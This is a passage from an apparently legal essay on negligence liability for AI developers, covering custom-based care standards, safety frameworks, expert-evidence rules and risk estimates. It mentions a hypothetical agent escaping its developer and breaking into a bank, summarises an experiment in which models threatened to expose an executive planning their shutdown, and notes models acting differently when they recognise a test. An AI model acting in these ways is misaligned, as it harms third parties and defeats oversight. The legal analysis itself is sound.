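Models that a developer runs but has not released are a harder case. If an agent escapes from the developer's computers and breaks into a stranger's bank, the developer's lawyers could point out that Groban contrasted research decisions with products that had "actually reached the market", and that this agent never did. But Gilead's patients complained about the absence of a second drug, and nobody could be sure that it would have replaced the first. The stranger would complain about what a running model did, so a court would not need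 to guess whether some other model would have passed its trials, won approval and found customers.

The ruling would also do little to help a developer that had already built a safeguard and failed to apply it. Anthropic, for example, left its bioweapon filters off its contractors' conversations while using them elsewhere, so it was not deciding whether to fund uncertain research.

Developers may find the N.N.V. ruling more useful, because so many disputes about AI concern precautions. A developer could argue that it owed no duty because experts disagree about whether monitoring works, so nobody could have foreseen that better monitoring would prevent the injury. But the California court was protecting an association that gave advice to others. The San Diego blood bank, which supplied the infected blood, won instead because N.N.V. had no evidence that it had breached the standard of care.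 A developer controls its own model, so it is in much the same position as the blood bank. A court should therefore ask whether the developer's choice of safeguards was reasonable, as the federal judge did in the Red Cross case.

The closest equivalent to the AABB would be an industry body that publishes voluntary safety standards for AI. In California, such a body could argue that it owes the public no duty when it chooses in good faith between competing expert opinions, although Kremer wrote only about medical associations. In New Jersey, it could be liable if most developers followed its standards and it unreasonably rejected a safeguard, especially if its own experts had privately considered the danger more serious than the body admitted in public.

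## Is it a defence that respected experts or competitors did the same?

A developer that owes a duty of care can still argue that it took as much care as others in its field. Doctors usually win with this argument if they followed a practice that respected colleagues accept, even when other respected colleagues condemn it. Most other defendants can offer common practice only as evidence, and a jury may decide that the whole trade was careless. Courts have not settled which of these rules applies to AI developers.

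### When a profession is divided

The English rule dates from 1957, when a judge told a jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men". A psychiatric patient named Bolam had sued a hospital after electroconvulsive therapy, which induces a seizure, fractured his pelvis. He complained that the doctor had used neither relaxant drugs nor restraints and had not warned him of the risks, according to MDDUS's *Not the man on the Clapham omnibus*. Some doctors thought such precautions necessary but many others did not, as PolyU's *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* records, and the hospital won. Lawyers widely accept the rule as the test for professionals in every field, according to isurv's *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*, a summary written for surveyors.

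The House of Lords added a limit forty years later. Browne-Wilkinson (1997), in *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority*, considered a claim over a two-year-old with croup who suffered brain damage when respiratory failure stopped his heart. A doctor had failed to come when called, but the hospital argued that she would not have put a tube into his airway anyway, and that this would have been a proper decision. According to the extract in isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, a judge may reject expert opinion that is "not capable of withstanding logical analysis", but this will very seldom be right. Timms Law's *Clinical Negligence* notes that the Lords found the defence experts' opinion logical, so the claim failed.

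English judges defer less to doctors about warnings. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that a doctor must tell patients about the material risks of a recommended treatment, even if other doctors would not, because patients are entitled to decide which risks to run. Professional opinion still determines which alternative treatments are reasonable enough to mention. The cardiologist in that case was not negligent in failing to mention anti-inflammatory drugs to a man who later died, because responsible doctors shared her view that the drugs were unsuitable for a patient who was not in pain.

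In Pennsylvania, a doctor's defence depends on how many experts support the treatment. Dr John Chidester used a tourniquet while operating on Billy Jones's leg in 1979, and Jones was left with nerve damage. Experts disagreed about the technique. The trial judge told jurors not to hold Chidester liable if a "reputable and respected" body of experts supported it, and they found for him. In *Jones v. Chidester*, Papadakos (1992) ordered a new trial because that instruction would let a small minority excuse a defendant. The doctor has a complete defence only if a "considerable number" of respected specialists would have done the same. They need not be a majority, and Papadakos declined to name a figure. The defendant must prove that the treatment has this support.

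Justice McDermott, concurring, explained that the doctrine applies to the choice of treatment. A doctor who chooses a recognised treatment still has to carry it out properly.

### When nobody takes the precaution

*Osborn v. Irwin Memorial Blood Bank* (Perley, 1992) went further in protecting accepted practice. Michael Osborn caught HIV from blood he received during heart surgery in February 1983, when he was less than a month old. His family's experts testified that the blood bank should already have been using the hepatitis test later disputed in *Snyder* and *N.N.V.*, and should have questioned donors more closely. A jury awarded the family $750,000, but the trial judge set aside the finding of negligence, and the California Court of Appeal agreed.

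In early 1983, no blood bank in the country was using the hepatitis test to screen for AIDS. Irwin had begun asking donors about their sexual orientation even though the only published standards still called such questions "inappropriate". Perley held that a blood bank must show the skill and care that other blood banks ordinarily show, and that the family's experts could not "second-guess an entire profession". He feared that lay jurors with the benefit of hindsight would overrule people who understood the subject.

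The case also shows why an industry's common practice may deserve less weight. Thomas Asher, who ran a company that supplied blood products, testified for the family that blood banks had been slow to respond because they were regional monopolies. His own company had started rejecting donors with low counts of a type of white blood cell, but Perley did not treat this as blood banks' practice. In a decision from the same year, which Perley cites, Colorado's Supreme Court accepted that the prevailing practice on testing might itself have been deficient.

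Following the practice of other blood banks did not protect Irwin on every point. Michael's parents had found relatives and 35 colleagues willing to give blood for him, but a receptionist told them, wrongly, that Irwin did not accept donations for a named patient. Perley sent the claim over that statement back for a new trial, because the first jury had not heard evidence that Michael's rare blood type would have ruled out most of these donors. Likewise, a developer that tells customers something false about its safeguards could not defend itself by showing that its competitors' safeguards were no better.

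### When a whole trade is too slow

In March 1928 the tugs *T. J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia towards New York without working radio receivers. Four other tugs on the route heard a forecast of strong winds and took shelter, according to LexPlug's *The Tj Hooper*, but these two carried on, and two of their barges sank in a gale. In *The T. J. Hooper*, Judge Hand (1932) upheld the ruling that the tugs were unseaworthy without radios. In a passage that Perley quotes, he reasoned that an entire trade can be too slow to adopt useful equipment, so courts rather than the trade ultimately decide what care requires.

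This is the normal American rule outside the professions. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes the decision as a comparison between the cost of a radio and the value of the cargo lost without one, which is essentially the Hand formula that the same judge set out 15 years later. But some tugs already carried receivers, so Hand did not have to condemn a universal practice. His ruling is therefore most useful to a claimant who can point to a competitor that took the precaution.

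Washington's Supreme Court applied Hand's reasoning to doctors. Barbara Helling had seen the same eye doctors since 1959, but they first tested her for glaucoma when she was 32 and had already lost most of her sight. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine tests for patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. In *Helling v. Carey* (Hunter, 1974), the court nevertheless held the doctors negligent as a matter of law, because the test was cheap, harmless and reliable, and early treatment could have prevented the damage.

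Hunter did not work out what testing everyone would cost. If a test cost $10 (an invented figure), finding one case of glaucoma would cost about $250,000 among patients under 40 and about $400 among older patients, 2 to 3% of whom had the disease. Preventing blindness may well be worth $250,000, but the answer is less obvious than Hunter made it sound, and this estimate leaves out false alarms and repeat tests. Perley quotes a later commentator who found no convincing evidence that routine testing was cost-effective even for patients over 40.

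Justice Utter, who agreed with the result in *Helling*, thought it odd to call doctors careless when they had done everything their profession required. He considered the ruling closer to strict liability. Most commentators disliked the ruling, but Washington kept the rule. The state's Supreme Court held in *Gates v. Jensen* in 1979 that a new statute had not abolished it, and later read another statute as adopting a standard of reasonable prudence, according to LexPlug's *Harris v. Groth*.

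### Would AI developers count as professionals?

Choi thinks the professional rule, which he calls customary care, is arguably the better fit for AI developers because their methods are changing quickly and one standard of reasonableness might not suit every kind of company and product. Under customary care, a developer could follow a minority approach even if most specialists thought it wrong. Developers would still have to testify in court about their customs, which would make those customs public, and courts could still condemn obviously unacceptable practices. Choi suggests that specialists list the worst practices in AI development, as some organisations already do for cybersecurity.

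Fathom, an advocacy group, also worries about lay juries. On its blog, fathomai, it sympathises with the juror who must decide whether a company chose the right tests ten years earlier, in a field that has since changed completely. It wants experts to write the standards and keep them up to date.

The first argument against treating AI developers as professionals is that they need no licence and no professional body can strike them off. American courts have generally refused to recognise "computer malpractice". In one of the best-known cases, *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal judge in New Jersey did not think that technical complexity alone justified a new kind of professional liability. The claimants in such cases wanted programmers treated as professionals because professional status brings burdens as well as protection. For example, courts often dismiss negligence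 claims for purely financial losses, but Choi notes that this restriction does not apply to malpractice claims.

A patient also chooses a doctor and can ask about the risks, unlike someone whose bank is attacked by an escaped AI agent. And a frontier AI developer's practices depend on executives' decisions about budgets and release dates as well as its researchers' technical judgement. Perley's argument for trusting collective wisdom is less persuasive when the people who set the custom profit from a low standard. American courts should therefore probably treat developers as ordinary defendants and treat competitors' practices only as evidence. English courts already apply *Bolam* well beyond medicine, so a developer would have a better chance of obtaining the professional rule there.

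The choice could decide a case. Suppose five companies sell scheduling agents to hospitals. Two require a doctor's approval before the agent moves an urgent patient down the list. The other three do not, because their researchers, with some outside support, believe busy doctors approve everything. A patient dies after the agent misjudges his case, and his family sues one of the three.

| Approach | Likely result |
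|---|---|
| *The T. J. Hooper* | The jury considers what all five companies do, but may find the omission careless |
| *Osborn* | The developer wins unless the family's experts show that approval by a doctor has become accepted practice |
| *Jones* | The developer wins if it proves that a considerable number of respected specialists would leave the step out |
| *Bolam* and *Bolitho* | The developer wins if responsible experts support the omission for reasons that survive logical analysis |
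| *Helling* | A judge could require the step if it were cheap, harmless and plainly effective, but the dispute over whether it works makes that unlikely |

Even under the English approach, the developer might have to tell the hospital that the agent can misrank urgent patients. The reasoning about warnings in *McCulloch* concerns patients' right to make decisions about their own bodies, so it does not automatically extend to software customers. But a hospital, like a patient, needs to know about a risk before it can decide whether to accept it.

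### What counts as custom among a handful of companies?

So few companies develop frontier AI that two or three of them can change what is normal. Choi sees some reason to expect common standards, because the companies use similar methods and few others have the skills or money to join them. A small group can also share commercial pressures. If each company leaves out a safeguard because its competitors do, their agreement is weak evidence of whether the safeguard is worth having.

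At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Publishing a framework is now common practice, but that alone rarely helps a claimant, who has to name a particular precaution that the defendant left out. Testing whether a new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it is specific enough to count as a custom, and so is filtering dangerous answers.

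Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, can already carry legal weight through negligence law. But a standard carries that weight only if it is specific. Choi points out that the NIST framework leaves the choice of measurements and limits to "human judgment", and that NIST admits experts lack agreed ways to measure risk. A jury would learn little from hearing that a company had followed the framework.

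California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company takes account of national and international standards and of best practices on which the industry agrees. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to resemble SB 53, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

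Neither act gives injured people a right to sue for a violation or makes compliance a defence to negligence. The documents can still serve as evidence. A claimant could use one company's framework to show that a safeguard was feasible for another, and a developer could use its competitors' frameworks to show that its own precautions were normal.

Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety statute can itself count as negligence, but only if the statute was meant to protect that kind of person from that kind of harm. The catastrophic risks in SB 53 involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so the family of a single hospital patient would struggle to rely on the statute. Even after a catastrophe, a judge might hesitate to apply the doctrine, because the company rather than the legislature wrote the rules that the company broke.

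### When a company breaks its own rules

American courts usually let a jury hear that a company broke its own safety rules, but those rules do not define reasonable care. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle in a shop's garden section. The trial judge told jurors they could treat the company's manual as evidence of what it recognised as ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial, because a company may ask its staff to be more careful than the law requires, and courts should not discourage that.

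A company's safety framework can help a claimant by showing that the company had recognised the risk and suggesting that the precaution in the framework was practical. The company can reply that its rule went beyond reasonable care, or that it had a good reason to depart from it. It could also protect itself in advance by writing the framework vaguely. SB 53 may encourage this, since making fewer commitments lowers the risk of breaching one.

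Changing a policy is different from breaking it. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards, and in February 2026 it dropped this unilateral commitment. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research, which might make the world less safe. Anthropic kept some commitments of its own, including regular risk reports, and separated them from measures it thought the whole industry should adopt.

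Critics reply that a promise to stop means little if a company can withdraw it when competitors press ahead, because that is when the promise matters most. They fear that without a fixed stopping point, the danger could grow gradually without ever forcing a decision. In November 2026 The Next Web reported on a statement by prominent scientists and others that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement's organisers cited the February decision as one of their reasons.

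Someone injured by a later Anthropic model could not claim that the company had broken a promise it had already withdrawn. The claimant could offer the old policy as evidence that Anthropic had once thought a pause both possible and reasonable. Anthropic's argument about its competitors would only partly answer that evidence. If its own agent had broken into a stranger's bank, pausing that model would have prevented the break-in, whatever other companies released. But a jury using the Hand formula would also have to count what society loses when a careful developer stops, and might well decide that reasonable care did not require a pause.

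A claimant could more easily use the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters. If that lapse had led to an injury, a respected school of thought favouring fewer filters would have done little for Anthropic's defence, because Anthropic had not decided to follow it.

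## Which expert testimony about AI risk would a court admit?

Both sides in an AI case will need experts to explain what developers knew and what a safeguard would have achieved. Before a jury hears an expert, the judge decides whether the testimony is sound enough to consider. If the judge excludes a claimant's only expert on an essential question, the claim usually ends without a trial.

### How judges screen experts

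The older American test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923). A man accused of murder wanted to use evidence from an early lie detector that measured blood pressure. The court excluded it because scientists had not generally accepted the technique. New York, Illinois and Pennsylvania still use versions of this test.

Federal courts dropped it after a case about Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Two children with serious birth defects sued the manufacturer. Its expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused birth defects. The children's eight experts relied on animal and cell experiments, the drug's chemical structure and unpublished reanalyses of the earlier studies. Blackmun (1993), in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, held that general acceptance was no longer essential. A judge should instead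 ask whether the testimony is reliable and relevant to the dispute. He suggested several factors, none of them decisive:

- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and has done so
- whether other scientists have reviewed and published it
- its known or potential error rate, and whether standards govern its use
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it

The children still lost their case, because in 1995 the Ninth Circuit applied the new test and excluded their experts, partly because they had not published their Bendectin work. The court also required evidence that the drug had at least doubled the risk, which Californian law did not require in *Johnson*. The manufacturer had already withdrawn Bendectin in 1983 because of the lawsuits. In 2013 the FDA approved a drug with the same two active ingredients.

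The Supreme Court added to the test twice. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on a study of infant mice injected with massive doses. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great, however confident the expert is. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), it held that judges must also screen testimony from engineers and other experts who are not scientists. A tyre specialist had examined a burst tyre by eye and touch and blamed a defect. The Court upheld the exclusion of his testimony and said that an expert must be as rigorous in court as in ordinary professional work.

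Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as amended in December 2023, the side that offers an expert must convince the judge that the expert more likely than not used sufficient data and reliable methods, and applied those methods reliably. The amendment's drafters thought too many judges had been leaving these questions to juries. They also said that an opinion can be reliable enough to admit without being correct.

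States can set their own tests for expert testimony. Georgia's appeals court treats its rule as "materially identical" to the federal one, according to Alston & Bird's *Toxic (Re)Tort*. Under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), California judges exclude opinions that are speculative or unsupported by the underlying material, but they may not choose between competing experts.

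### Silicone, benzene and acetaminophen

Lawsuits over silicone breast implants show what can happen when juries decide before there is enough scientific evidence. In 1991 a jury in San Francisco awarded Mariann Hopkins $7.34 million against Dow Corning for connective tissue disease. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in 1994 and found her experts' testimony admissible. Manufacturers offered a $4.25 billion settlement that year, and Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in 1995.

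Larger studies then failed to find a link between silicone breast implants and diseases of the whole body. A federal judge in Oregon excluded the claimants' causation experts in 1996 after consulting independent advisers. In 1998, a panel of neutral scientists appointed by the judge in charge of the federal cases found no good evidence of a link. The Institute of Medicine agreed in 1999, though it found that implants often ruptured, hardened or caused infections. Claims about diseases of the whole body mostly failed after that, although Dow Corning still paid claimants under its bankruptcy plan.

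Hopkins's lawyers also used company memos in which employees worried about leaks and inadequate testing. The memos were good evidence that Dow Corning should have investigated further, but they could not show that silicone causes connective tissue disease. A jury angry about the company's failure to investigate may demand less proof of causation.

Strict screening can also keep out sound reasoning. In *Milward v. Acuity* (2011), a refrigeration technician blamed benzene for his rare form of leukaemia. Benzene was known to cause related leukaemias, but this one was so uncommon that there were few good studies of it in exposed people. His expert combined several kinds of evidence, including what benzene does to chromosomes. The trial judge found each kind inadequate, but the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, held that the expert could reasonably draw a conclusion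 from all of them together. The technician still lost, because in 2016 the same court upheld the exclusion of the expert who would have testified that benzene caused the technician's own illness.

The most important recent ruling concerns acetaminophen (paracetamol), the painkiller in Tylenol. Parents allege that taking it during pregnancy caused their children's autism or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In 2023 a federal judge in New York excluded all five of their experts, and later dismissed about 550 cases. On 13 July 2026, in *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co*, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, reinstated three of the experts. The court did not decide whether the drug causes either condition.

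The main expert, Andrea Baccarelli, is the dean of Harvard's school of public health. He used the Bradford Hill criteria, a standard set of considerations for deciding whether a statistical association is causal. They include how strong and consistent the association is, and whether larger doses are followed by more disease. Most of the studies he relied on found that autism and ADHD were less than twice as common among exposed children. The trial judge objected that he had analysed the two conditions together and had played down studies that pointed to genetics. The Second Circuit answered that other scientists, the FDA and Johnson & Johnson itself had also grouped such conditions, and that Baccarelli had explained why he preferred some studies to others. A judge should keep out "junk science" but leave genuine scientific disputes to the jury.

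In the same ruling, the judges upheld the exclusion of two other experts. One, Stan Louie, said that taking the drug for 28 days doubled the risk. The studies he cited had compared women who took none with women who took it for anything from about four weeks to a whole pregnancy. A doubled average risk across the second group does not show that 28 days is enough to double it. The other expert had not explained how he weighed the Bradford Hill criteria against each other.

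Alexander (2026), in *Second Circuit Disappoints with Big Reversal*, criticises the court for asking whether the experts' methods were generally accepted instead of whether the experts had applied them reliably. The criticism is only partly fair, because the court excluded Louie for applying his method badly. Kenvue, which makes Tylenol, called the ruling procedural in *Second Circuit Court of Appeals Ruling* and said there was no proven link. The law firm Hollingsworth LLP (2026) announced on 31 August that it would support Kenvue's petition for a rehearing by the full court. The US Supreme Court has not settled how strict judges should be about expert testimony, and in May it declined to hear a dispute about the Rule 702 standard (Mealey's, *High Court Refuses To Hear Challenge To Expert Ruling*, 2026).

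### The social media cases

The lawsuits over social media addiction are closer to AI, because the alleged injury is psychological and the product is software. Young users say that features like endless scrolling and frequent notifications harmed their mental health. In California's state courts, the companies tried to exclude all 11 of the claimants' experts on general causation, but Judge Carolyn Kuhl allowed 10, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* (2025).

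In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), the companies objected that many of the studies found only correlations at a single point in time. They also objected that the studies did not separate the effects of a platform's design from the effects of other users' posts, and federal law largely protects the companies from liability for those posts. Finally, they pointed to a National Academies report, which had concluded that the literature did not show social media changing adolescent health across the population.

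Kuhl thought most of these points were matters for cross-examination. The experts had reviewed a body of research, and a general causation expert does not have to show that design is the only cause of harm. She relied on a 2024 Californian ruling about diesel exhaust, in which the court warned against turning away the first victims of a new hazard merely because the scientific literature is incomplete. She contrasted these experts with one in an earlier diabetes drug case, who had relied on a single study of people and admitted that its result could have been due to chance.

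A jury later awarded one user, K.G.M., $6 million against Meta and Google, as AEI's *Public School Districts and Social Media Addiction* reports. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Both companies appealed in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) and *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

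Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who is handling the parallel federal cases, also admitted much of the claimants' causation evidence. Malinowski, Cianciola and Hutchinson (2026), in *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced*, argue that the 2023 amendment was meant to stop this kind of leniency. They are defence lawyers, but stricter rulings by other federal judges give their argument some support.

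Courts applying state and federal rules can reach the same result. In lawsuits alleging that heavy metals in baby food cause autism and ADHD, a California state judge excluded two experts in December 2025 (Mealey's, *Experts Connecting Metal In Baby Food To ASD/ADHD Out In California Case*, 2025). A federal court in the same state excluded the claimants' general causation experts a few months later (Brothers, Drosick and colleagues, *A Recipe for Exclusion*, 2026).

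Research on chatbots and emotional dependence has some of the same weaknesses as research on social media, and there is less of it. A judge like Kuhl might admit testimony from an expert who reviewed all the chatbot research and explained its limits, but probably not from one who relied on a single small survey.

### Evidence of cause and evidence of notice

Nearly all of these rulings concern whether a product can cause an injury. Foreseeability depends on what warnings existed before the injury, and evidence can show that a company was warned without proving the warning right. In 2021, for example, 13 scientists published a statement, with 78 other signatories, urging pregnant women to be cautious with acetaminophen. They did not conclude that it causes autism or ADHD, and other scientists objected that the statement could push women towards less safe drugs. A claimant could still use the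 statement to show that manufacturers knew of a possible risk from 2021.

Under the rules of evidence, a customer's complaint is normally hearsay if a lawyer uses it to prove that the product hurt the customer, but not if the lawyer uses it only to prove that the company had received a warning.

Courts have accepted the argument most readily for reports of earlier injuries. In *Benedi v. McNeil-P.P.C.* (1995), a man who regularly drank wine with dinner needed a liver transplant after taking Tylenol. A federal appeals court let the jury hear about reports of similar injuries, holding that earlier incidents need not resemble the claimant's as closely when they serve only to show that the company had notice of the danger. Asbestos claimants have likewise called Barry Castleman, who wrote a history of the subject, to tell juries what researchers had published and when. In 2011 the US Supreme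 Court let investors sue the maker of a cold remedy for keeping quiet about users who had lost their sense of smell, even though the reports were too few to be statistically significant. That was a securities case, but the Court reasoned that doctors and regulators act on such reports, so a sensible company would take them seriously too.

Judges resist the argument in two situations. One is when an expert tries to tell the jury what a company knew. Kuhl barred a psychologist, Gary Goldfield, from saying that the platforms "knew or should have known" of the danger to children, because he had no special expertise in what companies know. He could still say that their internal documents were consistent with his findings. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, could describe discussions he had witnessed at the company, but he could not give an expert opinion that social media causes depression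 or anxiety. A claimant may therefore need one witness on cause and another on notice.

The other is when a claimant offers evidence of notice in place of evidence of cause. In the litigation over the contraceptive device Mirena, the trial judge excluded the claimants' causation experts, and in 2017 the Second Circuit refused to let the claimants rely on the manufacturer's own statements instead. The order of proceedings can have the same effect. In the acetaminophen litigation, the parties agreed to address general causation first, so the judge dismissed the cases before anyone had decided whether the companies should have given a warning.

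A judge can also exclude reports of earlier incidents if jurors are likely to treat them as proof of cause. The usual compromise is to admit the reports and instruct the jury to consider them only as evidence of notice, although jurors may find that instruction hard to follow.

### Four kinds of AI evidence

There is little case law on evidence about AI risk, so the following are predictions. The table applies Blackmun's factors.

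| Evidence | Testing | Peer review | Error rate and standards | General acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident records | Investigators can check them against system logs | Rare | Nobody knows how many failures go unreported | Good as warnings, poor as measures of frequency |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Others can repeat them on the same version of the model | Patchy; developers publish many results themselves | Scores have a margin of error, but tests may miss abilities | Developers and government testers use them widely |
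| Laboratory demonstrations of misbehaviour | Others can repeat them if they have the instructions and the model | Patchy | Rates are known for the scenario, not for ordinary use | Good evidence of what can happen, disputed as a forecast |
| Personal estimates of the probability of catastrophe | Nobody can test them in advance | Journals review surveys, not the judgement behind each answer | No known error rate or agreed method | None; experts' estimates vary enormously |

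Incident records would be the easiest to admit. A hospital employee who saw the scheduling agent misrank patients can describe what happened without being an expert, and complaints to the developer can show that it had notice of the problem. An expert who used the same records to calculate how often the agent fails would have more trouble getting that testimony admitted, because hospitals report some failures and overlook others. The expert would also need to know the total number of decisions the agent had made.

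A court would probably admit expert testimony based on capability tests if the expert claims no more than the tests show. If a model breaks into a test network, it has the ability to do so. Failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. The testers may not have found the right instructions, or the model may have performed differently because it recognised the test. Test results therefore support a claimant's assertion that a model could do something more directly than a developer's assertion that it could not.

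Such tests need not come from academic research. Béjar had tested Instagram's safety features using methods that security engineers use at work, and Kuhl did not object to the lack of academic literature supporting those methods. This is encouraging for AI testers, many of whom work in companies or government, but it is not a strong precedent, because Meta had not challenged Béjar's opinion that the features were ineffective.

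Laboratory demonstrations raise the problem in *Joiner*, because experimental conditions may differ greatly from those in which someone was hurt. In 2025 Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in a fictional company, where they could read and send email. In one scenario a model could discover that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose him. The researchers had built the scenario to leave the model few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use.

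An expert could use this experiment to show that developers had reason by mid-2025 to expect an agent with access to email to misuse private information. It would not show how often agents do so in real offices. A developer might argue that the models behaved this way only because the scenario was obviously a test. But in one version, Claude Opus 4 made the threat in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed to be a test. This weakens the objection but doesn't prove that models would behave the same way in ordinary use.

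A court would probably exclude experts' personal estimates of the chance of catastrophe. An expert who puts the chance of extinction at 20% usually cannot describe a method that another expert could follow to reach the same figure. Some forecasters have good records on questions that resolve within months or a few years, but no one has a record of predicting extinctions. The estimate would also have little relevance to most claims, which concern much smaller harms.

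A court might still admit the surveys of AI researchers to show that concern was widespread, if the claim is about the general kind of catastrophe the surveys covered. An estimate by the developer's chief executive does not have to satisfy Rule 702 when a claimant offers it as the company's statement, but the judge could exclude it if it was likely to frighten jurors more than inform them.

In states that use the *Frye* test, a new method of testing AI could be harder to use in court until more researchers accept it. But a judge there would usually have less reason to examine how the expert got from the results to the conclusion.

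### Exclusion can hurt either side

Strict screening usually helps defendants, because claimants have the burden of proof. If a judge excludes both sides' experts on whether a doctor's approval would have saved the heart patient, the patient's family will probably lose. But the rule applies to defence experts too. In March 2026 Gonzalez Rogers barred the social media companies from presenting expert testimony that social media is not harmful for children (Daily Journal, *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial*, 2026). In July a judge in Los Angeles barred part of an analysis by Snap's expert because it came too late (Daily Journal, *Judge narrows expert testimony ahead of second social media bellwether trial*, 2026).

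An AI developer could easily run into the same problem. Suppose its expert wants to testify that the chance of an agent escaping was one in a million because the model had done well on alignment tests. The claimant could ask how the expert converted test scores into that probability, and cite METR's doubts about whether such tests can rule out misalignment. If the expert has no good answer, the judge should exclude the figure. The developer could still describe the tests it ran and the precautions it took, which might persuade a jury that it had been careful.

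### What system logs can prove

Clarence Borel's doctors could see the damage in his lungs, but they had no record of each asbestos fibre he had breathed in or whose insulation it came from. Claimants in toxic-substance cases have to rely on averages from studies of other people. An AI agent often leaves a much better record. Its logs may show what information it received, which patient it moved down the list and when, and whether anyone overrode it. If the logs show that the agent delayed an operation, the patient's family may not need a study of whether scheduling agents can cause such delays.

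Investigators may also be able to repeat the event, whereas nobody could repeat Borel's working life with a respirator. They could give the same version of the agent the same hospital data, add the confirmation step that the family says was missing, and see whether the urgent case still moves down the list. Because models can give different answers to the same input, investigators would have to run the test many times and report how often the change helped. The test would not settle whether a busy doctor would have read the warning. Nor would it settle whether prompt surgery would have saved the patient, so the family would still need a heart specialist to testify.

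Logs are less helpful for psychological injuries. A transcript shows what a chatbot wrote to a user in distress, but not whether the user would have come to harm without it. The parties would again need mental health experts to testify about causation, and would have much the same argument as in the social media cases.

The developer usually holds the logs, and it may delete them after a few weeks or fail to record important steps. Claimants can ask a court to order the developer to disclose them. If the developer deletes logs when it should expect a lawsuit, a federal judge can impose penalties. If it deleted them to keep evidence from the other side, the judge can tell jurors to presume that the logs were unfavourable to it.

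## How is care judged when estimates of the risk differ a thousandfold?

Once a judge has let both sides' experts testify, a jury may hear one estimate of a risk that is hundreds of times higher than another. The Hand formula requires a single probability of harm, so the choice of estimate can decide whether the defendant was careless. The exception is a precaution, such as an early warning, whose burden is so small that even the lowest estimate would justify it.

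### From one in a million to one in a thousand

N.N.V.'s claim over HIV in donated blood failed before a jury could weigh the risk, but Kremer recorded each side's estimates. In June 1983 the AABB and two other blood organisations announced that about one patient in a million might have caught AIDS from a transfusion. Two of N.N.V.'s experts put the risk much higher, Roy Dawson at one in 10,000 and David Smith at one in 10,000 or 20,000. A third, Theodore Koerner, had seen a Red Cross memo that gave a rate of one in 1,000.

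If we count each infection as a loss of $5 million and assume that the hepatitis test would have prevented 21% of cases, as one of the doctors estimated, the value of testing in the Hand formula is the risk × 0.21 × $5 million. Regulation's *AIDS and the Blood Bankers* (1986) reported that over three million Americans received transfusions each year. Multiplying that number by each risk estimate gives a rough number of cases a year.

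| Estimated risk | Who gave it | Cases a year | Value of testing, per transfusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Blood organisations, June 1983 | 3 | $1.05 |
| 1 in 20,000 | Smith's lower figure | 150 | $52.50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Dawson, and Smith's higher figure | 300 | $105 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Red Cross memo | 3,000 | $1,050 |

Suppose that testing the blood for one transfusion cost $25, including the good blood thrown away. (This figure is invented. Nobody knew the real cost in January 1983, because only one company made the kits.) Testing would then be worthwhile if the risk was above about one in 42,000. The blood banks put the risk below that, which would justify their refusal to test, but everybody else put it above.

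The $25 figure doesn't count patients who might have died because blood ran short. At a risk of one in 10,000, the test would have saved about 21 patients in every million, so testing would have done more harm than good if the resulting shortage killed more than 21 in a million. The federal judge in the Red Cross case found no proof that anyone could have estimated such numbers responsibly by January 1984.

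The dates of the estimates matter because a court cannot blame the AABB for ignoring a number that nobody had yet calculated. Only the lowest estimate clearly dates from before N.N.V.'s operation in December 1984. Kremer could not tell whether Smith and Dawson had calculated their figures by then or later. He gave no date for the Red Cross memo, and Koerner did not know whether the AABB had seen it.

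A court could still ask whether the AABB should have doubted its own estimate. The estimate counted only people who had already fallen ill, and because AIDS usually takes years to develop, it missed most of those infected recently. The shipyard survey of asbestos workers had the same flaw. In December 1983 the AABB told its members that 40 possible cases were under investigation. With three million patients a year, a risk of one in a million would have produced about nine cases in three years.

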